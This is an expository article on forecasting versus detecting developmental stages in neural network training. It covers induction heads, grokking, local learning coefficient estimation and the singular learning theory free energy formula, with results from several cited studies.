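# Can developmental stages in neural network training be forecast, or only detected afterward?

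## Developmental stages and what it means to forecast one

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Often, little seems to change for long stretches of training, and then the network quickly acquires a new ability or internal structure. A developmental stage is the period of training between two such changes, and a transition is the passage from one stage to the next.

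Two related fields study these stages. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, studies how the preferred kind of solution changes as the amount of data grows. Developmental interpretability uses that theory, among other tools, to track how structure forms inside neural networks. Most results in both fields concern transitions in training runs that had already finished. Predicting when the next transition will happen or what it will change is harder, and the evidence that it can be done is recent and comes mostly from small networks.

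### Loss, training steps and checkpoints

Training needs a score to improve. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that in fact came next, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, lowers the loss by small steps. At each step the training program draws a batch of examples, computes the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

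*w*(t+1) = *w*(t) − η ∇*L*(*w*(t))

Here *w*(t) stands for the weights after t steps, *L* for the loss on the batch, ∇*L* for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. Practitioners mostly use refinements of this rule, such as Adam and AdamW, and often use "SGD" as a loose name for the whole family. The rule has no term for stages, so any regularity in their timing has to come from the data, the architecture, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate.

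A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Researchers can load it later to measure things that nobody thought to measure during the run. A training curve plots one such measurement, most often the loss, against the number of steps or the amount of data processed. When a network might memorize its training data, researchers plot one curve for that data and another for test data, which they hold back from training as a check.

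### Induction heads

The best-known transition in language models involves induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Modern language models are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". This works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training.

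The copying takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The induction head in the later layer can then find the position whose record matches the current token and copy the token at that position. A standard single-layer transformer cannot chain these operations, so it never forms induction heads.

In models with more than one layer, the heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Olsson and colleagues also tracked how much the models gained from a long context by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. The gain was under 0.15 nats before this window and about 0.4 nats after it, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the models typically gave the 500th token about one and a half times the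 probability they gave the 50th. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

The previous-token head is a precursor, an internal structure that forms early enough for researchers to measure it before an ability appears. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) found this head in place before the copying ability in public checkpoints from three families of language models.

### Grokking

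Grokking is generalization that arrives long after the network has memorized its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). In their most striking example, they trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, arithmetic in which whole numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. The network reached close to perfect accuracy on the training half in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and it needed nearly 1,000,000 to reach the same accuracy there. For this run, Power and colleagues left out weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero and helps such networks generalize, to show how late generalization can come.

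The network kept changing during the long plateau. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 and, once it had generalized, worked out how it added. The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations, and gets the answer from the resulting angle. It does this at five speeds of rotation, called "key frequencies". Deleting those frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while deleting the other 95% slightly improved performance.

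Nanda and colleagues then went back over the run with two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while a mechanism forms. One is the loss with only the key frequencies kept, and the other is the loss with only those frequencies removed. Both changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. From this evidence, they divided training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, after the general mechanism has formed. While that mechanism was forming, test accuracy barely changed for thousands of steps.

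### What "phase transition" can mean

Researchers often use the phrase "phase transition" for both events, but it covers at least three different claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer the computations inside networks, uses it for any qualitative shift in behavior or representation, without assuming that behavior and representation shift together or suddenly.

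The weakest claim about a developmental stage is that a measurement stays flat, climbs steeply and then flattens again. Part of that shape can come from the choice of measurement. A score that counts only exactly correct answers may jump while the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly. Gradual changes can also combine to produce an abrupt one. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which this happened as many attention heads gradually became induction-like.

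*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) makes a much more exact claim about the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights after seeing the data. It defines a Bayesian phase transition as a jump of the posterior from one region of weights to another as the number of training examples grows. The critical sample size is the number of examples at which the second region becomes more probable than the first. The transition is measured in examples, and its definition doesn't depend on anyone running SGD. The paper tests the theory on a tiny network whose solutions take the form of regular polygons. The theory placed the change from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and samples drawn from the posterior showed it between 600 and 700.

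Chen and colleagues did not observe SGD making that transition. SGD has its own transitions, in which training stays near one flat point of the loss, then drops and stays near the next. Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Chen and colleagues conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies each of these transitions, but they say explicitly that either kind can occur without the other.

The phrase can also mean a change of mechanism, in which the network comes to compute its answers in a new way. In grokking, for example, the network goes from recalling sums to computing them by rotating around a circle. Showing such a change requires examining the network's internals, because a curve alone cannot distinguish a new mechanism from the strengthening of an old one. In the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, the test curve changes abruptly while the underlying mechanism grows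 gradually, so forecasters have to specify which kind of event they are predicting. The term "phase transition" fits best in the Bayesian case, where it has a mathematical definition, and plain "transition" is enough for the rest.

### Four grades of knowledge

What someone knows about a transition depends on how much of the run they needed to see.

The least demanding grade is detection afterward, from checkpoints on both sides of the change. Most of the literature falls in this grade, including some work that sounds predictive. The progress measures for grokking rise before the jump, but computing them requires a list of key frequencies that Nanda and colleagues obtained from the fully trained network. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes preceding behavioral ones are retrospective in this way. Such a measure can still become a forecasting tool if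 researchers fix its definition and apply it to new runs before they know the outcome.

Recognizing a change while it is under way requires more than detecting it afterward. In a comment on *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), the research agenda that gave the field its name, Mikhail Samin asked whether one could look at a network and see the algorithm it was going to grok. Daniel Murfet, a coauthor of the agenda, replied that training and test performance are lagging indicators. In his group's limited experience, the learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a solution is, had shown that a transition was in progress earlier than performance did. He did not know whether that was early enough to catch structure as it began to form.

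A forecast made during the run uses only measurements available before the change starts, and either a theory or experience from earlier runs. A precursor is the natural basis for such a forecast. Because the forecast uses measurements from the run itself, it can differ between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

A forecast made before training can use only the data, the architecture and the settings. For example, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simplified transformer on a minimal task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context should therefore roughly quadruple that time. A law of this form gives only a ratio, so someone must train at least one network to predict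 the actual time, and the prediction is the same for every random seed.

### When and what

Researchers can try to forecast when the next transition will happen or what structure or ability it will bring. Success at one implies little about success at the other. Howe forecasts when induction will appear in networks where researchers already know that it will. Conversely, a researcher who has taken apart one network that learned modular addition has good grounds to expect rotations in the next one, but may not know at which step they will take over.

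Forecasts of what will develop also vary in how specific they are. "The network will stop memorizing", "it will add by rotation" and "it will use these five frequencies" are all claims about the same future structure, and each is much harder to make than the one before. The hardest ability to forecast is one that nobody has yet seen in any network. People find precursors by studying the finished structure, so such an ability has no known precursor.

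### Scoring a forecast

Testing forecasts of when an ability will appear requires measuring how far ahead they come, as well as whether they correlate with the actual timing across many runs. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed, and the copying ability appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400. He compared a rule that raised an alarm when the previous-token head passed a fixed strength with one that did so when the training loss fell below the threshold that, in hindsight, worked best. Both ranked the runs from earliest to latest equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the alarm from the previous-token head came a median of 975 steps before the ability, and the alarm from the loss a median of 50 steps before. Howe calls the loss rule "a nowcast, not a forecast" because it detected the change as it was happening.

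So a score has to include lead time, the number of training steps between a forecast and the event it forecasts. Lead time alone is not enough, because a rule that raises an alarm at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead and never misses an event. Its false alarms show up only in runs where the event never happens. These runs are hard to collect, since a network that has not grokked yet may just need more steps. Howe created them by removing all repetition from the training data, so the network gained nothing by learning to copy, or by cutting the network to one layer, so induction heads could not form.

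A useful forecast also comes with a margin of error. Interval coverage is the share of runs in which the event falls inside the forecast range, so a 90% interval should contain the event in about nine runs out of ten. Coverage means little without the interval's width, because an interval as long as the run contains every event. In Howe's 30 runs, always guessing the middle of the observed range would have been wrong by at most about 900 steps, so an interval has to be much narrower than that to add anything. Howe's intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 held-out runs.

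For all of these scores, the forecaster should fix the rule before the test runs exist, because a threshold chosen in hindsight makes the rule look more accurate than it is. The forecaster should also define the event in absolute terms, because nobody can date an event such as "reaching half of the run's best score" until the run is over.

### Why advance notice matters

Researchers study transitions partly for safety reasons. Olsson and colleagues noted that if abilities can form abruptly, undesired or dangerous behavior could too. Hoogland and colleagues later set out an agenda to detect structural changes during training, trace them to a subset of the weights, and relate them to everything else the network had learned. Ideally, they wrote, developers could intervene to prevent dangerous capabilities or misaligned values from forming, or "abort training when we detect these transitions".

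John Wentworth, an alignment researcher commenting as johnswentworth, thought that this understated the case. He argued that things change slowly between transitions, so observers can extrapolate behavior, but that extrapolation fails at transitions, which makes them the points that matter most for safety. The argument is persuasive for behavior but less clear for internal structure, since grokking shows that a mechanism can form gradually even when performance jumps. Whether forecasting is possible at all depends largely on how often this happens. The agenda also raised the possibility that only a small fraction of important structures form in transitions, in which case even perfect forecasts of them would miss most of what a developer needs to know.

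Detection shortly after the fact already serves some of these purposes. A developer who learns that a worrying structure formed in the last thousand steps can stop the run, go back to an earlier checkpoint, or have evaluators examine the new structure. In large models the induction-head transition comes perhaps 1–2% of the way through training, so even a slow detector would find it with most of the run remaining. But detection doesn't give developers time to change the data before the structure forms. It also can't show that no further transition will follow once a checkpoint has passed its safety tests, which is why Barez and colleagues warn that tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. And it can't date a change more precisely than the interval between saved checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues had about 15 checkpoints for their large models and counted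 this as a weakness, because two changes can appear to coincide merely because both fell between the same pair of checkpoints.

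## Observation: finding stages in saved checkpoints

The stages researchers find in saved checkpoints depend on what they measure. The progress measures for grokking relied on knowing the mechanism the trained network used, but a method for finding unknown stages has to work without such knowledge. One such method, from singular learning theory, uses the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how complex, or how tightly constrained, a solution is.

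### The local learning coefficient

Suppose training has reached weights *w*\* at a low point of the loss. Now accept any nearby weights whose loss is worse by at most a small tolerance ε, and call the volume of all such weights V(ε). As the tolerance shrinks, the volume shrinks too, and the LLC, written λ, gives the rate:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Here c is a constant. The full formula can also contain a logarithmic factor, which doesn't affect λ. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ.

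Networks with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrate what λ means. If the loss is *a*² + *b*², the acceptable weights fill a circle of radius √ε and area πε. Halving the tolerance ε halves the area, so λ is 1. If the loss is *a*², *b* has no effect and the acceptable weights form a strip along the *b* direction. Halving the tolerance divides the strip's width by √2, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *a*² + *b*⁴, *b* has only a weak effect near the minimum, and λ is 3/4.

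A weight with a quadratic effect therefore contributes 1/2 to the LLC, a weight with a quartic effect 1/4, and an unused weight nothing. A low LLC means that many changes to the weights leave the loss nearly unchanged, which theorists call degeneracy. A high LLC means that more of the weights must be set precisely, so researchers also use the LLC as a measure of complexity. Ordinary curvature, which comes from second derivatives, can't distinguish a quartic effect from no effect, because at the minimum it is zero in the *b* direction both for *b*⁴ and for a loss without *b*.

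### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced a workable estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). It samples weights around the checkpoint and averages how much worse they do:

λ̂(*w*\*) = nβ · ( E[*L*(*w*)] − *L*(*w*\*) )

Here *L* is the loss on n examples, β is a setting called the inverse temperature, and E is an average over weights drawn with probability proportional to

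exp( −nβ *L*(*w*) − (γ/2) ‖*w* − *w*\*‖² )

The first term in the exponent favors weights with low loss. The second keeps the samples close to the checkpoint, and γ sets how strongly.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles training with noise added. It starts at the checkpoint's weights, and at each step it draws a batch of examples, moves the weights slightly down the slope of the loss, pulls them slightly back toward the checkpoint, and adds random noise. Researchers record the loss along the way, average it over several independent chains of steps, subtract the checkpoint's loss, and multiply by nβ.

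The result matches the volume definition in simple cases. If the pull toward the checkpoint is weak, the noise raises the loss by an average of 1/(2nβ) for each quadratic direction. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the contribution the definition assigns to that direction. The same calculation gives 1/4 for a quartic direction.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions, so theorists can calculate their LLC exactly. The estimates were close to the exact values, but the sampler's diagnostics varied widely between networks, even at the same step size, and poor diagnostics may indicate poor estimates. *From Global to Local* (2025) used such exact values as a benchmark for comparing samplers.

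No one knows the exact LLC of a transformer. The LLC is also defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. In practice, estimates stay stable if the pull toward the checkpoint is strong enough, but there is no accepted explanation of why. The order of two estimates, or the shape of a curve through many, is more reliable than any single value.

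### Stages in a language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the estimator to divide two training runs into stages. They titled the first version, from February 2024, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. In a later title they claimed that degeneracy "Drives" stagewise development, and in the final one they replaced that verb with "and". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because the experiments show that degeneracy and stagewise development change together, and the researchers leave the causal question to future work.

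The first network was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3.4 million weights. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. The second network, with about 52,000 weights, learned in-context linear regression. Each training sequence contained up to eight input-output pairs that followed a hidden linear rule, with some noise. The rule changed between sequences, so the network had to infer it from the earlier pairs in the same sequence.

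They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, drew a lightly smoothed curve through the estimates, and looked for critical points, where the slope is zero or nearly zero. These can be peaks, troughs or brief pauses in a longer rise. Each critical point marks a boundary between two stages. The boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, how flat a pause must be to count, and whether the slope is taken against time or its logarithm (they used the logarithm). Once researchers make these choices, a program can find the boundaries without further judgment.

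Both runs had five stages. LM stands for the language model and LR for the linear regression model.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common longer sequences and uses token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
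| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None identified |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Makes the best prediction that ignores the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples in the context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Becomes less reliable on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same decline continues |
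| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None identified |

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC only to locate the boundaries between stages. They identified what happened in each stage with separate measurements, many of them designed to detect structures already known from earlier work.

The model's predictions matched bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another in the training data, most closely at about the end of LM1, when the model was within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. Erasing the model's information about token positions began to hurt its predictions at that point. During LM2, the model became much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens, such as the pieces of "Linux".

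The induction circuit formed last. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the preceding token during LM3 and LM4. In LM4, two second-layer heads began to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, as induction heads do. At the same time, the model's performance on late tokens improved relative to early ones.

The regression model also began with a simple prediction. The hidden linear rules in its training data averaged zero, so the best guess without any context was zero, and the model moved toward that guess during LR1. It learned to use the context in LR2. In LR3 and LR4 it improved slightly on typical sequences but got worse on inputs much larger than most in training. Many weights in its final normalization layer, which rescales signals before the output, went to zero. Weights that multiply a zero have no effect, so this may explain part of the fall in the LLC.

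The stages in which the LLC falls are hard for existing theory to explain. Accounts of saddle-to-saddle dynamics describe networks that learn increasingly complex solutions, and the standard examples of Bayesian transitions also end in a higher LLC. Hoogland and colleagues note that Watanabe's free energy formula favors a lower LLC when the loss is equal, but they say that fully explaining these stages remains an open problem.

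In the regression model, the LLC found boundaries that statistics based on ordinary curvature missed, since those statistics revealed only one of the four boundaries. But two of the four were plainly visible in the loss curve, so the LLC's advantage was mainly in the later part of that run.

### Following individual heads

A single number for the whole network can't show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC for one attention head at a time in the same kind of language model. For a weight-refined LLC, they let the sampler change only that head's weights. For a data-refined LLC, they measure the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. The two refinements can be combined.

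The curves for different heads were similar at first and then diverged. A standard clustering program, given only the curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions. Induction heads and other heads that follow a simple procedure ended with low values, while heads that store many multigrams (common token sequences that may have gaps) ended with high values.

The refined LLC also led to predictions about what the heads do. The two induction heads had nearly equal values on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code, so Wang and colleagues inferred that it had specialized in patterns common in code. They then removed each head in turn and checked where the model's predictions worsened most. As expected, removing the head with the higher value on code did more damage on repeated punctuation and special characters.

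Their most original finding concerned the multigram heads, which at first stored multigrams independently in each of the two layers. To track what these heads stored about simple multigrams, they used the output of a one-layer transformer as test data. Around LM3, the refined LLC on this data began to fall in the first-layer multigram heads and rise in the second-layer ones. This suggested that the first-layer heads were storing less about simple patterns and starting to support the second layer instead. Interventions on the network were consistent with this: at about the predicted time, one second-layer head that closes brackets began to depend on the first-layer heads for nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses.

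This prediction of what a structure does succeeded, and it shows that the LLC can lead researchers to mechanisms they did not know about. But the prediction concerned a finished run. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads by their behavior at the end of training, and they write that they could not have clustered the curves without seeing how the curves evolved.

### Detection work in 2025 and 2026

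Other detection methods don't need the weights. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) counted correct words in the text that a small transformer produced during training. It compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate and has a variance equal to its mean. Around epochs 230–250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), two measures of departure from that distribution showed a sharp cusp at the same time. The counts briefly moved toward Poisson behavior and then became more regular than independent events would be. The paper concludes that such transitions occur at any scale, but one small model is weak evidence for that. Observers can also recognize a cusp only after the curve has turned.

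*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applied the sampling method to many more parts of a network. In its developmental experiments, the sampler could change a single head, a single feed-forward block, a whole layer or the full model. The test data were strings of brackets, and the loss counted only the closing ones. The experiments produced 49,588 usable estimates. Each took little compute, with two chains and 60 recorded draws per chain after a warm-up. For natural text, the researchers covered 144 components but only 12 checkpoints. A brief stage can easily fall between widely spaced checkpoints, and LM3, for example, took up just 4% of its run.

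### Smooth parts and sharp curves

A curve can be steep without an abrupt change inside the network. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues argued that the phase change in which induction heads rapidly form results from the interaction of three interdependent subcircuits. These subcircuits group five computations, two in the previous-token head and three in the induction head. To study how the computations form in isolation, the researchers controlled selected parts of the network during training.

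This can happen, for example, when an ability needs three parts and its strength is the product of theirs. If every part is at half strength, the ability is at one-eighth, and if every part is at 90%, it is at 73%. If the parts grew at a constant rate, the ability would improve slowly for a long time and then steeply.

Muşat and colleagues found a similar structure in their simplified transformer. They described its training with 19 quantities. Only three became large, and together those three perform exactly the steps of an induction head. The head emerged just as well, and slightly sooner, without the other 16. The sudden drop in loss therefore came from the joint growth of those three quantities.

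This is a serious objection to treating a stage boundary as the moment a network becomes a different kind of system. It is a weaker objection to the stages that Hoogland and colleagues describe, because their definition doesn't require abrupt change. LM4 lasted 8,500 steps, about a sixth of the run, and they expect changes in larger models to be even more gradual. They also place boundaries where the LLC levels off or changes direction, not where performance jumps, and the steady growth of a few parts does not obviously explain why the LLC would fall.

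That reply is incomplete because the LLC of a whole network is itself an aggregate. A plateau might appear because one part is becoming simpler while another becomes more complex. Researchers can check this with refined LLCs, whose curves tend to have critical points at similar times for heads of the same type. But the curves differ markedly between types, so a boundary for the whole network summarizes several overlapping developments. Gradual growth helps forecasting because researchers can measure it before the ability appears.

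### Why the method looks backward

The boundary rule needs checkpoints from both sides of a boundary. The language model's LLC peaked at step 6,500, but nobody could have known it was a peak until later estimates came in lower. Pauses are even harder to identify at the time, because a pause counts only if the curve is flatter there than shortly before and after. Smoothing adds to the delay, since later estimates change the smoothed curve at earlier steps.

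Stages take longer to detect when LLC estimates are noisy. In the regression model, the standard deviation across estimates repeated with different random numbers averaged 4.2, which is more than the LLC's total rise of 3.56 during LR5. In the language model, estimates late in training were so noisy that Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusions from signs that LM5 might contain further stages.

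A monitor that runs during training would also need its sampler settings in advance. Hoogland and colleagues chose theirs mainly by comparing settings on final checkpoints, then checked them on some earlier ones, because settings that work late in training can fail early on. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) instead tested settings on a small subset of runs and checkpoints, looking for a range of step sizes that gave a constant estimate. Settings from an earlier run could solve this problem for similar networks. Compute is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the language model took about 200 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for training it, but using fewer sampling chains reduced this to roughly the compute used for training.

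Even if the LLC could be measured promptly and precisely, its curve would not show what comes next. A rise shows that the solution is becoming more complex, but not what the network is learning. The size of the rise doesn't show this either, since the LLC rose far more while the language model learned common token sequences than while it formed induction heads. LM5 is the clearest example, because *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studied the same stages by measuring how network components respond to changes in the data and still listed the main changes in LM5 as undetermined.

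Repetition across runs is a better basis for prediction. Hoogland and colleagues trained each network with five random seeds. LM1 to LM4 appeared in every run of the language model, and LR1 to LR5 in every run of the regression model, with little variation. Someone training a sixth copy could reasonably expect the same stages in the same order. That forecast relies on having seen the earlier runs, and it may not carry over to a different setup. The induction heads in LM4 formed between roughly 0.9 and 1.7 billion tokens, at about 100,000 tokens per step. In Olsson and colleagues' models, which had different data, vocabularies and settings, induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A forecast based on those models would have put the induction heads in LM4 after step 24,000, well after they formed.

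In November 2026, Barez and colleagues similarly found that LLC studies had largely matched transitions to known events after training, and that nobody had yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred.

### What changes before behavior does

Some measurements changed early. The language model's LLC began to fall at step 6,500, about 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads formed and the model began to benefit from a long context. A monitor that confirmed that peak within 1,000 steps would still have given some warning. This fits Murfet's remark that the learning coefficient had shown transitions in progress before performance did.

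However, a falling LLC would be an unreliable warning that induction heads are about to form. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model, which cannot form induction heads. Its LLC also fell, between steps 400 and 900, just before the model began to learn longer token sequences. In both language models, the fall came before a visible bump in the loss, so it may be an early sign that some reorganization is under way. But in the regression model, the LLC fell for 280,000 steps without any new ability appearing.

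Easily measured changes can also occur while performance is flat. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* examined mostly shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks, where a long plateau often ends in a sudden improvement. During the plateau, the networks often developed an interpretable partial solution. Their outputs also tended to be repetitive, and their internal representations of different tokens became nearly parallel. A main bottleneck was how slowly the networks learned the right attention pattern. An attention pattern that improves while the loss stays flat is a plausible precursor to the sudden improvement. Repetitive output shows that the network is still on the plateau but doesn't indicate when it will leave.

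Another measurement, the composition score, gave the earliest sign of the induction circuit. It uses the weights of two heads to measure how strongly the later head reads from the directions the earlier one writes to. The two heads that would become induction heads began to read from first-layer heads near the start of LM2, soon after step 900. That was more than 7,000 steps before LM4 and, according to Hoogland and colleagues, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

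A lead of that length would be very useful, but the finding is not yet a forecast, because Hoogland and colleagues picked the second-layer heads to examine after seeing which ones became induction heads. Those heads also composed at first with first-layer heads that played no part in the final circuit, and their connection to the previous-token heads stood out only later. At step 1,000, an observer would have seen several connections growing without knowing which would last. A fair test would have to apply a fixed threshold to every pair of heads in new runs.

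## Bayesian theory: when one solution should replace another

Singular learning theory uses the LLC in a formula that forecasts how much data it should take for the more accurate of two competing solutions to become more probable than the simpler one. An LLC curve alone can't show what a network will do next. The formula applies to an ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities when new data arrives. Nobody trains large networks this way, so the forecast is useful only to the extent that SGD behaves similarly.

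### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. After n examples, the probability of weights *w* is proportional to

φ(*w*) · exp( −n*L*(*w*) )

Here φ is the prior and *L* is the average loss on the n examples. The loss has to be the negative log-probability that the network gives to the data. Adding up this quantity over a region of weights gives the region's total weight in the posterior, and the free energy is the negative logarithm of that total:

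F = −log ∫ φ(*w*) exp( −n*L*(*w*) ) d*w*

A region with lower free energy is more probable. If two regions differ by 3, the lower one is about 20 times as probable.

Watanabe showed that when n is large, the free energy of the region around a solution *w*\* is approximately

F ≈ n*L*(*w*\*) + λ log n + c

where λ is the LLC and c stands for lower-order terms, including the effect of the prior. The middle term follows from the definition of the LLC. With n examples, a learner can hardly distinguish weights whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of weights within that tolerance of the solution is proportional to (1/n)^λ, so the region's total weight is roughly exp(−n*L*(*w*\*)) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of that product gives the first two terms.

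Now compare a simple solution A with a solution B that is more accurate but more complex. Let ΔL be the amount by which B's loss is lower, and Δλ the amount by which its LLC is higher. Without the lower-order terms, the two free energies are equal when

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

The n that solves this equation is the critical sample size. B's advantage in accuracy grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for its complexity grows only with log n, so B always becomes more probable once n is large enough. If B is both more accurate and simpler, it is more probable from the start and there is no transition to forecast.

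### From pentagon to hexagon

Chen and colleagues tested this prediction on a tiny network called the toy model of superposition, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic devised to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, compresses them into two, and then estimates the original six. It has 18 weights. Each input has two, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, and each output has one, a constant added to it called a bias.

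In the hexagon solution, the six arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon. In the pentagon solution, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In a variant called 5+, the network also ignores the sixth input but always outputs 1/12 for it, that input's average value.

In this model, researchers can find the LLC by counting the directions that change the loss. Rotating all the arrows together never changes it, so at most 17 directions count. At the hexagon, all 17 have a quadratic effect, and each contributes 1/2, for a total of 8.5. At the pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss. This removes three more directions, leaving 14 and an LLC of 7.

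| Solution | LLC | Loss | Contribution of the prior to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 | at least 3.62 |
| 5+ | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

The hexagon's loss is lower by 0.02055 and its LLC is higher by 1.5. The ratio Δλ/ΔL is therefore about 73, and n / log n reaches 73 when n is about 445.

Chen and colleagues' own figure, 601, is higher because they include the prior's contribution to c. Their prior is a normal distribution centered on zero, which makes large weights less probable. The hexagon has longer arrows and more negative biases than the pentagon, so the prior penalizes it more and it replaces the pentagon later. The pentagon's unused bias can be arbitrarily negative, so its contribution in the table is a minimum and 601 is the highest value this version of the calculation can give.

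To test the prediction, the researchers sampled from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo program, which visits each region of the space of weights in proportion to its probability. For each dataset size, they generated 10 datasets, kept 3,000 posterior samples per dataset, and sorted those samples by the polygon they formed. The resulting counts gave the observed range of 600 to 700 examples. The formula also implies that one variant of the square should never be the most probable solution, even though it has a lower loss than the plain square. A version with five inputs confirmed this.

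The match at 600 is uncertain, however, because the paper defines the probability of the data using half the squared error but uses the full squared error in its table of losses and its prediction. The formula should use the loss that matches the probability model. Halving the losses would move the predicted crossing to about 1,010 examples without the prior's contribution and 1,317 with it, roughly twice what the samples showed. The simplest explanation is that the sampling program used the full squared error, in which case prediction and observation agree and only the written definition is wrong. But the paper's description of the sampling refers to the halved version, so confirming this would require checking the code.

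Even if the match is sound, the forecast needs accurate inputs. An error of 0.5 in the LLC difference would move the crossing from 601 to about 780 examples, and LLC estimates for even a small transformer are noisier than that. The switch is also more gradual than the word "jump" suggests. By the formula, the pentagon is ten times as probable as the hexagon at about 470 examples, and the reverse is true at about 730.

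### The same polygons under SGD

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. Training paused at the polygons and their variants, and whenever the loss dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated LLC rose. These transitions were uncommon. In one set of 30 runs that started near a square, seven had one.

Based on these results, they conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies each SGD transition, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. For most of the transitions they observed, the free energy formula gives a sample size at which the posterior would move between the same two solutions. For two others, the calculation was inconclusive because the crossing would come at so few examples that the lower-order terms matter a lot.

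Forecasting requires the reverse of this hypothesis, that SGD will follow when the posterior moves to a new solution. This is false for the best-tested case in the toy model, since Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon. At 1,000 examples, most posterior samples were hexagons, some were pentagons and very few were 5+. Yet some of the SGD runs, which also used 1,000 examples, went from the pentagon to 5+. The formula puts the crossing between those two solutions at about 1,600 examples, more than the training set contained. These runs are still consistent with the hypothesis, which requires only that a crossing exist at some sample size, but a forecast based on the posterior would have predicted the wrong solution for them.

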